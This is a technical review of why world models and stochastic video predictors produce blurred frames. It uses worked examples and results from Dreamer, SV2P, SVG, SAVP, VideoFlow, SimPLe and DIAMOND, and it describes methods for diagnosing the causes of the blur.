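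These sums show which choice has the lower loss. Training may not find it, because a gain of a few hundredths of a nat is tiny compared with the errors in the rest of the frame. The Atari game Video Pinball is a possible example. DreamerV2 matched or beat competing agents on most games, but not on this one. Hafner and colleagues suggest that the reconstruction loss provides little training signal for representing the ball, which occupies a single pixel, but they did not test this explanation.

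If the ball is white on black and could be at any of the frame's 4,096 pixels, storing its position lowers the reconstruction loss by about 0.50 nats. With DreamerV2's Atari settings, it also raises the encoder's KL penalty by 0.17. The loss therefore favours storing the ball, but so weakly that the network may never have learned to do it.

DreamerV3 also learns from reconstructed pixels, and it scored 940,631 on Video Pinball, compared with 775,304 for MuZero, which has no decoder. So a pixel loss does not rule out good play with a tiny ball. DreamerV3 has about nine times as many parameters as DreamerV2 and differs in many other ways, so its score does not show which change helped. In Breakout, another game with a small ball, DreamerV3 scored 384 and MuZero scored 799.

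These agents depend heavily on what the pixel loss leads the model to store. When Hafner and colleagues prevented the image loss from shaping DreamerV2's latent states, performance fell on 51 of 55 games. For the first Dreamer, they compared reconstruction with two alternatives that need no decoder. Reconstruction worked best on most tasks. Training the latent states to be identifiable from the images solved about half of the tasks, and predicting rewards alone was not enough.

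### Latent states between two outcomes

Imagined frames can blur even if the posterior latent contains every important detail. During imagination, the decoder receives samples from the prior, and in PlaNet and the first Dreamer the prior for each latent dimension is a Gaussian, which has a single peak.

Suppose a car is equally likely to turn left or right, and one latent number records the turn. The encoder outputs a mean of −3 for left and +3 for right, with a standard deviation of 1. The KL term trains the prior to fit both cases. The best single Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 3² + 1 = 10, the same as an equal mixture of the two encoder distributions. The mean of the prior is therefore an average over futures, but in latent states rather than pixels.

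The program samples from this wide curve, so most samples are not at the centre. But 36% of them lie between −1.5 and +1.5, compared with 7% of the latent states the encoder produces from real frames.

The picture decoded from such a sample depends on how sharply the decoder separates the two cases. For the best possible decoder, the odds that a latent value z means "right" are e⁶ᶻ to 1, so a value of 1 gives a single solid car. A second car appears at 10% or more of full brightness only if z is within about 0.37 of zero, which happens in 9% of imagined samples but only 0.4% of samples from real frames. An actual decoder has few training examples in this region and may blend the two pictures over a wider range.

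The single peak also increases the KL divergence needed to store an either-or fact. In this example it is ½ ln 10, or 1.15 nats, whereas a prior that gave each turn a probability of one half would need only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A Gaussian prior can therefore cause blur in a second way, by making small details less worthwhile to store.

### Categorical latent states

DreamerV2 replaces the Gaussian variables with 32 categorical ones, each with 32 possible values. A categorical prior can assign a probability of one half each to "left" and "right", and every sample is then one or the other, not a value in between.

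Hafner and colleagues compared categorical and Gaussian latent states on 55 Atari games, using a slightly earlier version of DreamerV2. The categorical version scored higher on 42 games, lower on 8, and within 5% of the Gaussian version on the other 5. The average score, as a share of the human world record and capped at 100% for each game, was 25% with categorical variables and 19% with Gaussian ones. Removing KL balancing lowered the average more, to 16%.

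The researchers write that they do not know why categorical variables help. One of their hypotheses, which matches the example above, is that a Gaussian prior cannot fit a mixture of Gaussian posteriors, while a categorical prior can fit a mixture of categorical ones. They also suggest that the sparse codes may generalise better, or that categorical variables may be easier to train or may suit abrupt changes, such as a defeated enemy disappearing from the screen. The experiment measured game scores, not the sharpness of frames, so it is only indirect evidence that single-peaked priors cause blur.

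Categorical variables still allow some impossible combinations, because the program samples each variable separately once it has computed the summary hₜ. If two variables both record which way the car turned, they will disagree in half of the samples, and the decoder must render a latent state that no real frame produces. The KL term discourages such duplication, because storing the same fact twice doubles the penalty. The encoder's loss in DreamerV3 likewise favours latent states that are easy to predict, which Hafner and colleagues say allows the model to predict the variables separately.

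### Dreamer 4

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, present Dreamer 4, which has a very different design. As in World Models, an autoencoder comes first, and a separate network then learns to predict its latent states. The researchers call the autoencoder a tokenizer. Its loss is

MSE + 0.2 × LPIPS,

after they rescale both terms to a similar size. The LPIPS term penalises a smooth patch where the real frame has texture more heavily than squared error alone would. The tokenizer has no KL term. It limits information by squeezing the latent state through a narrow layer.

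During training, the program hides a random 0–90% of each image's patches from the encoder, and the decoder must reconstruct the whole frame. Squared error favours filling each hidden patch with an average of what it might contain. This averaging applies to the current frame rather than future ones, and it stops after training, when the encoder receives complete frames. Hafner and colleagues found that hiding patches made generated videos more spatially consistent.

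The dynamics model generates latent states by removing noise in steps, as diffusion decoders do with images. In training, the program mixes a real latent state z₁ with noise z₀,

z̃ = (1 − τ) z₀ + τ z₁,

and the network has to recover z₁, with a loss based on squared error. When the signal level τ is 0, the input contains only noise. The best answer is then an average, which the researchers describe as the dataset mean. More exactly, it is the average of the latent states that could follow the earlier frames and actions. Dreamer 4 therefore does average over futures, but only at the start of generating each frame. As the noise decreases, the partly formed latent state favours one outcome more and more, and the average narrows to that outcome. The researchers also give pure noise only a tenth of the weight of clean data in the loss, because it has less to teach the network.

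Taking too few denoising steps can leave the result between two possible outcomes. Suppose the two possible latent values are −1 and +1, and an ideal network removes the noise in four equal steps using the ordinary method. A starting noise value of 0.5 ends at 1.00, but a starting value of 0.05 ends at 0.50, which matches neither outcome. About 8% of starting values end between −0.8 and 0.8.

Dreamer 4 uses four steps per frame but changes how the network takes them. The network also receives the size of the step, and it learns to make one large step match the combined result of two steps half as long. Hafner and colleagues call the method shortcut forcing. They measured its effect by adding one change at a time to a standard model and scoring videos of the game Minecraft by FVD, where lower is better:

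| Model | FVD |
|---|---|
| Standard model, 64 steps per frame | 306 |
| Standard model, 4 steps | 875 |
| Shortcut model, 4 steps | 329 |
| + predicting clean latent states, with the loss measured on them | 151 |
| + less weight on noisy inputs | 102 |
| Final model, after changes to architecture and training | 57 |

The final model also represents each frame with 256 spatial tokens, or groups of latent numbers, instead of 64. This increase lowered the FVD from 91 to 57 with the same sampling method, so a larger latent state also improved the videos. The table does not show how much blur each change removed, because FVD does not measure blur alone.

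Dreamer 4 generates frames of 360 by 640 pixels, 56 times as many pixels as in earlier versions. When a person played Minecraft inside the world model, the simulation was accurate enough for them to complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The model draws the inventory and crafting menus correctly, but the small pictures of items in them are sometimes unclear or turn into other items. The pictures may be unclear because the tokenizer failed to store their details. The changes from one item to another are more likely a fault of the dynamics model, which samples each new frame and has a memory of only 9.6 seconds.

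## What changed when video predictors began to sample futures

If blur comes from merging several futures into one picture, a model that samples one future at a time should produce sharper frames. Its uncertainty should appear as differences between samples, and the average of many samples should look blurred again. If blur comes from detail the model never stored, sampling should change little. From 2017 onwards, researchers built stochastic video predictors that allow this test. The first ones kept the pixel losses of the deterministic models, which makes the comparison fairly clean.

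### A latent variable for the outcome

*Stochastic Variational Video Prediction* (Babaeizadeh, Finn and colleagues, 2017) presented SV2P, which adds random latent variables as an input to the deterministic motion predictor of Finn, Goodfellow and Levine. These variables represent whatever affects the outcome but is not visible in the first frames, such as the weight of a toy that a robot is about to push.

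Training works in three steps:

1. An inference network receives the whole clip, including the frames that the predictor has yet to produce. It outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of 64 latent numbers.
2. The program draws the latent numbers from this distribution. The predictor combines them with the previous frame, and with the robot's action if the data include it, to produce the next frame.
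3. The loss adds the squared error of the predicted frames to a KL term, which pulls the distribution towards a standard normal.

At test time there are no future frames to encode, so the program draws the latent numbers from the standard normal distribution. This distribution is called a fixed prior because it is the same for every scene.

The inference network needs future frames during training. When Babaeizadeh and colleagues computed the latent numbers from past frames alone, the predictor did not use them because they added no information beyond those frames. With future frames, the latent numbers in training already reflect the outcome, as in Dreamer, so the pixel loss averages only over what they do not capture.

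Even when the inference network saw the future frames, ordinary training usually produced a predictor that ignored the latent numbers. The researchers solved this by training in three phases. In the first, the latent numbers were pure noise, and the predictor learned to predict without them. In the second, the researchers switched on the inference network but left out the KL term. The pixel error became very low, but the latent numbers were so unlike the standard normal distribution that random draws at test time would have given poor predictions. In the third, the researchers gradually raised the weight of the KL term. The pixel error rose again but stayed below its level in the first phase.

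### Shapes that can move in eight directions

The researchers first tested SV2P on artificial videos in which a triangle, rectangle or circle starts at the centre and moves in one of eight directions. The first frame shows the shape's size and colour but not its direction. The deterministic predictor drew the average of all the outcomes. SV2P drew a variety of futures across samples, and the shape always moved in one of the eight directions. When the predictor received codes from the inference network, it always predicted the right direction.

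Some samples still showed the average of two or more directions. Babaeizadeh and colleagues suspect that the codes for different directions overlapped. The fixed prior can add to the problem because it has a single peak, like the Gaussian prior in the earlier example of a car turning left or right. Random draws can therefore fall between codes that the inference network mostly kept apart.

On the BAIR robot-arm videos, the models received two frames and predicted the next ten. Without the robot's commands, the arm's movements are very hard to predict, and the deterministic model blurred the arm away. In each SV2P sample, the arm moved coherently and pushed objects along with it. When the models also received the commands, the differences between them were subtler and mostly concerned the pushed objects, whose mass and friction were still unknown. Sampling helped less when there was less uncertainty,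 as the merged-futures explanation predicts.

### A prior that anticipates uncertainty

Denton and Fergus (2018), in *Stochastic Video Generation with a Learned Prior*, changed both the inference network and the prior. Their model, SVG, comes in two versions:

| Model | Frames the inference network receives in training | Source of the latent numbers at test time |
|---|---|---|
| SV2P | The whole clip | Standard normal distribution |
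| SVG, fixed prior | All frames up to and including the one to predict | Standard normal distribution |
| SVG, learned prior | All frames up to and including the one to predict | A distribution computed from the earlier frames |

SVG's inference network outputs a new distribution at every time step, whereas SV2P uses one distribution for the whole clip. In the version with a learned prior, a third network receives the frames before the target and outputs its own mean and standard deviation for the latent numbers. The KL term then compares the two distributions:

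KL(q(zₜ | x₁, …, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)).

PlaNet's KL term also uses a learned prior, which can be narrow when the next frame is predictable and wide when it is not. A fixed prior supplies the same amount of randomness at every step, so the predictor must learn when to ignore it.

Denton and Fergus designed a test in which the uncertainty comes at known moments. One or two handwritten digits move across the frame at constant speed. When a digit hits a wall, it bounces off with a random speed and direction. The researchers compared SVG with a deterministic baseline that had the same encoder, decoder and recurrent network but no latent variables. The baseline drew sharp digits until one hit a wall, and then its predictions blurred. Samples from SVG showed the digit bouncing off in different plausible directions.

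The learned prior also indicated when the outcome was uncertain. The researchers gave it 500 videos of different digits moving in the same way. The prior's spread, averaged over the videos, rose when a digit hit a wall. With a deterministic predictor, the only such signal is the blur itself.

The researchers had set the rules of the bounces, so they knew the true distribution of futures. Before a collision, only one velocity is possible. Afterwards the possible velocities spread out almost evenly, until later collisions reshape the distribution. The researchers drew many samples from a version of SVG trained on single digits and measured each digit's velocity from pairs of generated frames. In the three examples they print, the sampled velocities closely match the true distribution for many time steps. This match is stronger evidence than sharpness, because a model could draw sharp digits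 and still send most of them the same way.

### Scoring the best of many samples

This check is impossible with real videos because each clip records only one future. Babaeizadeh and colleagues therefore drew 100 samples for each clip and scored the one closest to the real video. They argued that a good stochastic model should include the true outcome among its predictions. Later studies, including one by Denton and Fergus, adopted the practice.

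The result depends heavily on the number of samples. In the car park example, a sample with the car at the wrong exit has a squared error of 32, and all N samples miss the right exit with probability (2/3)ᴺ. The expected error of the best sample is therefore

32 × (2/3)ᴺ,

which is 21.33 for one sample, 14.22 for two and 9.48 for three. The averaged frame, with an error of 10.67, beats one or two samples and loses to three. On the BAIR videos without commands, SV2P also needed about three samples to beat the deterministic model. The number need not be the same in other data, but the reason is similar.

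Scoring only the best of 100 samples favours stochastic models, because a deterministic model gets a single attempt. Choosing the best sample also requires the true video, which isn't available when making a real prediction. The score ignores the other 99 samples, so a model that draws the right exit 5% of the time and nonsense otherwise will still include the right exit in 99.4% of sets of 100.

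In long videos, a blurred prediction may again have a lower squared error than all of the samples, because nearly every sample is wrong somewhere. If a robot arm chooses among three directions ten times in a row, it has 59,049 possible paths, and 100 random samples include the right one less than 0.2% of the time. This advantage of blur could explain why, on the BAIR videos, SV2P had a slightly higher PSNR than SVG after the first few frames, although SVG's samples were clearly sharper and had a higher SSIM throughout. Denton and Fergus point to PSNR's bias towards smooth images.

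### What sampling left blurred

SVG kept the robot arm crisp for 100 frames, but Lee and colleagues found that it blurred a jar when the arm touched it, as well as a baseball that the arm pushed. SV2P's frames were blurred from the start, even though it also drew samples.

Lee and colleagues attribute the remaining blur to the pixel loss. After the program samples the latent numbers, the decoder predicts each pixel value separately and outputs one picture. If the latent numbers determine how the arm moves but not how the jar tips over, the picture that minimizes squared error shows a sharp arm and a jar averaged over the ways it could tip. Sampling therefore removes only the averaging over outcomes that the latent numbers determine.

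Uncertainty cannot explain all of the remaining blur. In tests on KTH, a set of videos of people walking, running, boxing or waving, models usually receive ten frames before they start to predict. A deterministic model scored almost as well as the stochastic ones, so Lee and colleagues concluded that the ten frames leave little uncertainty. In a clip of a person walking, the deterministic model and a stochastic model without an adversarial loss both drew slightly blurry frames. If uncertainty about the person's position were the cause, the blur should have grown over time, but it did not.

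### Adding an adversarial loss

Lee and colleagues' SAVP model combines latent variables with an adversarial loss. Its encoder represents the change between two neighbouring frames with eight latent numbers. The full training loss has four parts: the absolute pixel error, a KL term with a fixed prior, and two adversarial terms from separate discriminators that score whole videos.

One discriminator scores videos made with codes from the encoder, and the other scores videos made with codes drawn from the prior. The second discriminator addresses a weakness of SV2P and SVG, whose predictors train only on codes from real frames but must use codes drawn from the prior at test time.

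"Stochastic Adversarial Video Prediction" compared its model, SAVP, with SV2P, SVG and two reduced versions of SAVP, one without the adversarial terms and one without the encoder. For each model, 25 people made a total of 1,000 judgements about which of two short videos was generated. If the generated videos were perfectly realistic, people would choose wrongly half the time.

- **Realism:** On the robot videos without commands, the purely adversarial version fooled people most often. SAVP came about halfway between that version and the one without adversarial terms. On KTH, SAVP was the most realistic.
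- **Diversity:** The researchers measured how much samples for the same clip differed in the features of a trained vision network. The purely adversarial version gave much more uniform samples than SAVP or the version without adversarial terms.
- **Accuracy:** They compared the best of 100 samples with the real video in the same features. On the robot videos without commands, SVG and the version without adversarial terms scored highest, with SAVP slightly behind and the purely adversarial version well below.

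Lee and colleagues averaged 100 samples for the same clip to show how much the samples varied. In the averages from SAVP, the arm faded over time because the individual samples had it moving in different directions. Each sample was sharp, but averaging them recreated the kind of blur that a deterministic predictor produces in a single frame. In the averages from the purely adversarial version, the arm remained visible because most samples showed nearly the same movement, which a viewer could not tell from one sharp frame.

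When the robot's commands were available, SAVP scored much lower on PSNR, SSIM and feature similarity than the version without adversarial terms. The researchers suspect that SAVP made too little use of the commands and so varied its predictions too much. Its predictions also had visible errors, such as an arm that disappeared and an object that smeared away in the later frames.

### Sampling without a squared-error decoder

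A model without a decoder that outputs a mean should avoid this type of averaging. Kumar, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *VideoFlow*, built one from a normalizing flow, a chain of reversible operations that turns a frame into a latent state of the same size. Running the chain backwards recovers the frame exactly. The probability of a frame also has an exact formula,

log p(x) = log p(z) + Σᵢ log |det(dhᵢ / dhᵢ₋₁)|,

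where hᵢ is the result after step i. The sum corrects for how much each step stretches or compresses the space of possible values. VideoFlow trains directly on this probability. Since every frame has its own code, the model also avoids averaging over images that share a code.

On the videos of moving shapes, VideoFlow always sent the shape in one of the eight directions. People took its videos for real 31.8% of the time, compared with 17.5% for SV2P and 16.4% for SAVP without adversarial terms. On the robot videos, VideoFlow fooled the judges most often when the researchers lowered the temperature to 0.6, which narrows the distribution of the latent numbers. The background objects then stayed still and clear, but the arm's movements varied less. At a temperature of 1, the arm moved more freely, but the background became noisy.

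Some blur persisted even in this model. In rollouts of 100 frames, the arm stayed very sharp, but background objects became noisier and blurrier if the arm had passed in front of them. Kumar and colleagues explain that each latent state can hold only what is visible in its frame. The model uses just a few past frames, so it loses information about an object that stays hidden for longer. This blur comes from missing memory, not from a squared-error loss or a lossy code, and the researchers expect that a recurrent network would help.

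### Opponents in an Atari game

Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues used sampling in a world model for training game-playing agents (*Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, 2019). Their system, SimPLe, predicts the next frame and the reward from the last four frames and the agent's action. For each colour channel of a pixel, it outputs probabilities for 256 levels of brightness, so it can represent a pixel that is either black or white without drawing it grey.

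The researchers first tried continuous latent variables like those in SV2P. The best weight for the KL term differed from game to game, and it was usually too small to make the codes in training match the prior. They replaced the continuous variables with 128 bits. In training, an inference network computes the bits from the input frames and the true next frame. At test time, a recurrent network predicts them in groups of eight, with each group depending on the earlier ones. If one group indicates an opponent on the left, later groups can be consistent with that, whereas drawing the variables separately cannot ensure consistency.

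A game with fixed rules can still require sampling. In *Kung Fu Master*, the screen always looks the same after the player defeats a group of opponents, but the next group varies and cannot be predicted from the past frames. SimPLe samples a possible group and draws it sharply, though sometimes with a different number of opponents from the real game.

Agents trained in the stochastic model averaged 17,257 points in this game, compared with 10,341 for those trained in the deterministic version, although scores varied widely between the five training runs. Across 26 games and seven configurations, the basic deterministic model never produced the best score. A deterministic model with memory did so in three games, so some of the apparent randomness came from giving the model only four frames.

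Sampling did not help with very small objects. In *Atlantis* and *Battle Zone*, bullets tended to disappear from the predicted frames, which Kaiser and colleagues list as the most common failure. If the program displays the most probable value for each pixel, a bullet vanishes whenever the bits do not record its position and no single position is likely enough. Absolute error made the car vanish from the car park for the same reason.

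### One denoising step or several

Diffusion models have since become a common way to sample futures. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) introduced DIAMOND, which generates each frame directly in pixels by removing noise in steps. The network receives the noisy frame, the previous frames and the actions, and is trained with squared error against the clean next frame. As in Dreamer 4, the first step therefore moves towards an average of the possible outcomes, and later steps move towards one of them.

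The researchers illustrated this with the Atari game *Boxing*. The agent controls the white boxer, so the world model receives that boxer's actions, but it cannot predict with certainty what the black boxer will do. With one denoising step, the model blurred the black boxer across several possible positions but drew the white boxer sharply. With several steps, it drew both sharply.

This comparison is one of the cleanest tests of the merged-futures explanation, because the trained network, the loss and the game stay the same and only the number of steps differs. The white boxer is a control within the same picture, since a network that could not draw boxers would blur both. In *Breakout*, where the next frame is predictable, a single step was enough.

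DIAMOND uses three denoising steps for all its Atari experiments. Its agents averaged 1.46 times the human score after about two hours of game experience, compared with 1.10 for DreamerV3. They did especially well in games where small details matter, scoring 132.5 in *Breakout* against DreamerV3's 31.0. IRIS, a world model that also samples but stores each frame as a set of discrete symbols, averaged 1.05. It sometimes drew an enemy as a reward and then as an enemy again in the next frame. DIAMOND avoids this partly because it does not compress frames into a latent state, so its advantage does not come from sampling alone.

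SV2P and SVG sample a few latent numbers that determine the outcome, and the decoder averages over everything those numbers don't determine. A diffusion model with enough steps instead samples the whole image, including texture and the edges of small objects. This can remove the blur that remained in SVG's jar, but only by filling in details that the model may have no evidence for.

Larger systems followed, including GameNGen, which Zidan and colleagues describe as adapting the image generator Stable Diffusion to simulate the shooting game *DOOM* at more than 20 frames per second. In October 2026, *Decoupled Drift-Diffusion World Models for Consistent Future Frame Prediction* combined a predicted average with sampled detail. Its variance map controls where the diffusion process may add randomness, so predictable areas stay close to the average while areas such as newly revealed background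 receive sampled detail.

### Sharp frames with invented detail

A sharp frame from a diffusion model is one sample from the model's distribution of possible futures, and some of its details may be invented. Alonso and colleagues trained a larger version of DIAMOND on 87 hours of *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*. The world model predicts frames at 56 by 30 pixels, and a second diffusion model enlarges them to 280 by 150. The final frame has 25 times as many pixels as the world model predicted, so much of its fine detail comes from what the second model learned about how the game usually looks.

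The content can also be wrong. When a player walks up to a wall and loses sight of the surroundings, the model may lose the player's location and generate a new weapon or a different part of the map. Because the recordings contained few attempts to jump again in mid-air, the model also lets players do this, though the real game does not. These frames stay sharp, so blur doesn't warn the player that they are wrong.

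Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied such errors in a model based on Dreamer 4. They trained it on 200 simulated tasks and describe three kinds of hallucination, their term for plausible pictures that do not match reality:

- The autoencoder may replace an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one. It reconstructed a new maze with the player and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from its training data.
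- The dynamics model may ignore the action and generate a future that would be plausible after some other action.
- A rollout may drift into impossible events, such as a ball in *Pong* that jumps back into play after a point.

The maze is a reconstruction, so uncertainty about the future did not contribute to the error. A decoder trained only with squared error would probably have blurred walls it could not identify, but this one was also trained with the perceptual measure LPIPS and drew clear walls in the wrong places. Similarly, it is harder to notice that a model ignores actions when the model samples. A deterministic model that ignored the action would tend to blur the results of different actions together, while a stochastic one can draw any of them sharply.

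Most of these errors seem to come from missing training data. On ten new tasks, the rollouts were at first about 12 decibels worse in PSNR than repeating the last real frame. After further training that included 50 human-played recordings of each task, they were 3.9 decibels better.

The researchers also tested whether differences between samples can predict errors. They ran the model several times from the same frames and actions with different random noise, then measured how much the predicted latent states varied, adjusting for the amount of movement in each task. Across about 9,000 test sequences, greater variation was associated with worse rollouts, with an absolute rank correlation of about 0.80. Two other warning signals did about as well.

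Hansen and Wang attribute the variation between samples to gaps in what the model has learned, but variation should also be high when the outcome is truly uncertain, as with the opponents in *Kung Fu Master*. Their error measure doesn't separate the two cases either, because it counts a plausible future as a bad rollout if it differs from the recorded one. The correlation therefore shows that disagreement between samples predicts errors, but not which kind of uncertainty caused them.

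### How much of the blur sampling removed

Sampling worked best when the uncertainty was about a large, simple object. It removed most of the visible blur from the bouncing digits and the black boxer, and in both cases the researchers compared models that differed in little else. These scenes have plain backgrounds and little texture, so a network can easily store the detail it needs. Sampling alone probably can't do much better than it did here.

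In natural video, merged futures seem to cause a smaller share of the blur, though no study here measured this directly. In the experiments of Villegas and colleagues, adding latent variables changed FVD much less than enlarging the network did. FVD reflects more than blur, but the comparison suggests that poor fit mattered more than merged futures in those models.

Driving scenes remained difficult for several years. In *Stochastic Future Prediction in Real World Driving Scenarios*, Akan (2022) wrote that long-term predictions from stochastic models still tended to be quite blurry, and attributed this to the difficulty of predicting pixels directly. Akan also noted that SVG takes its own predicted frames as input, so errors accumulate and later frames become blurred. A sample that follows a single future can therefore still lose detail with each step.

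## How to tell what a blurred frame means

Someone with access to a trained world model can draw many latent states for the same moment and decode each one. Comparing the decoded frames helps to show whether the uncertainty lies within each latent state or between different ones.

### Splitting the variance

Let X be the next frame and Z the latent state that the encoder infers from it. A decoder that minimises squared error turns Z into the average frame E[X | Z]. By the law of total variance, for a fixed past,

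Var(X) = E[Var(X | Z)] + Var(E[X | Z]).

The left side is the pixel variance given the past, summed over the frame. The first term on the right is the average variance that remains once the latent state is known, and the second is the variance across the pictures decoded from different latent states. The proof follows the same steps as the earlier one for the conditional mean.

A blurred frame from a single latent state points to variance within that state. Disagreement between decoded samples shows the variance between states. In the car park with three equally likely exits, the total is 10.67 whatever the latent state records:

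| What the latent state records | Variance within a state | Variance between pictures | What one sample looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exit | 0 | 10.67 | One solid car |
| Only "straight" or "turning" | 5.33 | 5.33 | One solid car, or two at half brightness |
| Nothing about the exit | 10.67 | 0 | Three faint cars |

In the middle row, "straight" has a probability of 1/3 and leaves no pixels uncertain. "Turning" has a probability of 2/3 and leaves 32 pixels equally likely to be black or white, with a total variance of 32 × 1/4 = 8. The average variance within a state is therefore 2/3 × 8, or 5.33. The variance between the two states' pictures is also 5.33, with 3.56 from the 16 pixels of the straight exit and 1.78 from the 32 pixels of the side exits.

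In every row, the average of many samples shows three cars at a third of full brightness, so only the individual samples distinguish the rows. One sample may not be enough, because a third of the samples in the middle row show a solid car, which doesn't reveal that the model cannot distinguish left from right.

### Measuring the split with real frames

Recorded videos make it possible to estimate both parts. Call the variance within states W and the variance between pictures B. If the decoder is well trained and the prior produces latent states in the right proportions, the expected squared errors are:

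- W for a reconstruction from the posterior latent
- W + B for the average of many pictures decoded from prior latents
- W + 2B for a single picture decoded from a prior latent

The last figure contains a second B because the sample also varies around the average, as in the earlier proof about random draws. In the car park table, the errors are 0, 10.67 and 21.33 for the first row; 5.33, 10.67 and 16 for the second; and all 10.67 for the third. Each clip records only one future, so the errors need averaging over many clips.

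The samples also give a direct estimate of B, which should match the gap between the first two errors. If the estimate is larger than the gap, the samples vary too much. If it is smaller, they may vary too little or centre on the wrong picture.

In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), encoding and decoding real frames gave an MSE of 0.00014 to 0.00043, while full rollouts with the same autoencoders gave 0.011 to 0.034. The highest reconstruction error was about 4% of the lowest rollout error, so the autoencoder accounts for little of the total. The comparison does not show how much of the rest came from unpredictable events and how much from bad predictions.

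A small reconstruction error can hide an important loss. If the ball in a video game is a single white pixel on a black frame of 64 by 64 pixels, a reconstruction that omits it has an MSE of about 0.00024, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. That error is typical for these reconstructions.

The same study included a control in which the models received actions from a different clip. On familiar kinds of data, the pixel error rose by 62% to 102%, which shows that the predictions depended on the actions. On unfamiliar data, it rose by only 20% to 26%. The models may have relied less on the actions there, or their errors may already have been so large that wrong actions added proportionally less.

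### Decoding the posterior and the prior

The simplest check compares two decoded pictures of the same moment. In a model like Dreamer, the tester supplies real frames up to time t − 1 and decodes the prior latent for time t. The tester then gives frame t to the encoder and decodes the posterior latent with the same summary of the past. The two pictures differ only because the posterior latent contains information from frame t.

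| Picture from the posterior | Picture from the prior | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | Blurred in the same way | The latent state lacks the detail, or the decoder cannot draw it |
| Sharp | Blurred | The prior latent lies between outcomes, or is unlike those the decoder trained on |
| Sharp | Sharp but different | The future is uncertain, or the prediction is wrong |

A posterior picture can be blurred because the latent state lacks detail or because the decoder fails to reproduce it. Training a larger decoder on the same latent states can help distinguish these causes. If it lowers the squared error on new frames, the latent states contained detail that the first decoder missed. If it doesn't, the detail may be absent, or the larger decoder may have failed too. The new decoder should be trained with squared error, because one trained with an adversarial loss can add sharp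 texture that wasn't in the latent state.

A sharp posterior picture may also be wrong, as with the invented maze walls described earlier. Hansen and Wang point out that the encoder, the dynamics model and the decoder can each fail on its own, and that later stages pass on and amplify an early error. The tester should therefore compare the posterior picture with the real frame before attributing an error to the prediction.

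For longer rollouts, *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) separates one-step errors from accumulated ones by comparing two kinds of rollout. In one, the model predicts a single step from each posterior latent, so every prediction starts from recent real information. In the other, it continues from its own predictions. In the paper's printed examples, the first stays close to the simulator while the second drifts away over time.

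### Decoding many samples

To see how much the latent states vary, the tester runs the model repeatedly from the same starting point and decodes each result. Sharp samples with a blurred average indicate that the latent states represent several different futures. Samples that all have the same blur indicate that the detail is missing from the latent state or that the decoder cannot render it.

The actions must be the same in every rollout. An agent that chooses its actions during the rollout may turn left in one and right in another, and the frames will then differ because of its choices. The temperature should also be 1, because any other setting gives a different spread from the one the model learned.

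The number of samples matters most for rare events. Twenty samples will almost certainly include each of the three exits. But if a pedestrian has a 2% chance of stepping into the road, there is a 13% chance that none of 100 samples will show it. Even when all the samples agree, the future may still be uncertain, because the model may have learned only one of the possibilities.

### A decoder that outputs a variance

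A researcher can also train a decoder to output a variance for every pixel. After ideal training, this equals Var(X | Z), the pixel's variance given the latent state, so it is low for a pixel on a grey wall and high for a pixel that could be black or white.

In practice the output includes the decoder's own mistakes. Ditria and Drummond started from the same loss as Kendall and Gal, which, apart from a factor of two, is for each pixel

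(x − μ)² / σ² + log σ²,

where μ is the predicted value and σ² the predicted variance. Its minimum is at the average squared error, which equals the true variance only if μ is the true average. If a weak decoder draws a certain object badly, it should report a high variance there.

Training can also be unstable. If the error is 0.1 and the network outputs a variance σ² of 0.01, the loss is about −3.6. If it outputs 0.0001 for the same error, the loss is about 91. Ditria and Drummond saw such spikes when the network output too small a variance, and added a term α/σ², with α between 0 and 1, to prevent them.

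This makes the best output variance equal to the average squared error plus α, so even a perfectly predicted pixel has a variance of α. A tester who wants the average squared error alone has to subtract α.

Adding a variance output during the original training may also change what the encoder stores, because it changes how much each improvement in the picture reduces the loss. Training the new decoder afterwards avoids this, but such decoders have their own limitations.

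### Decoders trained afterwards

Some world models learn without a decoder, and researchers add one later to visualize their latent states. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) removes the pixel loss from DreamerV3 and instead trains the model to predict features that the encoder computes from the next frame. In Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, the agent scored 16.2%, compared with 14.5% for DreamerV3, a difference that was not statistically significant.

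Hauri and Zenke trained a separate decoder to produce their pictures and blocked its training signal from reaching the rest of the model, so training the decoder could not change the latent states. A detail in its pictures usually means that the latent state contains information about that detail, but the agent may not use that information. For example, the agent could ignore a wall's texture even if the decoder reproduces it perfectly.

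A missing detail is also ambiguous. As in the Video Pinball example, the decoder may never learn to draw a one-pixel ball, even though the agent's network uses the ball's position from the same latent state. To find out whether the agent uses a detail, a researcher would have to change the part of the latent state that encodes it and see whether the agent acts differently.

It helps to know how accurate the decoder is before interpreting such pictures. *LePlanner* (2026) reports the accuracy of two decoders that turn 192 latent numbers into images. In a simple two-room environment, the decoder reached a PSNR of 54.8 decibels on new episodes, which is a typical error of about half a brightness level out of 255. Its pictures can therefore show how the world model behaves. In PushT, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block, the decoder was only 3.7 times better than always showing the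 average image. *LePlanner* describes this as good enough to locate the block but "not enough to treat blur as evidence about the model".

Another robot model shows how the posterior and prior check works with a decoder of this kind. In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), the decoded frames showed the position of the PushT block clearly but blurred its rotation. The blur appeared in reconstructions of frames the model had received as well as in imagined frames, so prediction cannot be the only cause. Irrelevant objects were almost absent from the imagined frames. In a second task, one such object appeared in the wrong place, and the researchers believe the decoder invented it.

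Decoders trained after the world model can still rule out some explanations. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a planning system that sometimes failed to control its agent. A decoder trained on the frozen model recovered the main layout and the agent's position from predicted latent states, and its images were only moderately worse than those decoded from encoded states. A complete loss of visual information therefore probably didn't cause the failures.

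### Whether the spread is too wide

The sampling check assumes that the model's samples vary by the right amount, which may not be true for Dreamer. *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Becker and Neumann, 2022) argues that the training method of PlaNet and Dreamer makes them overestimate how uncertain outcomes are.

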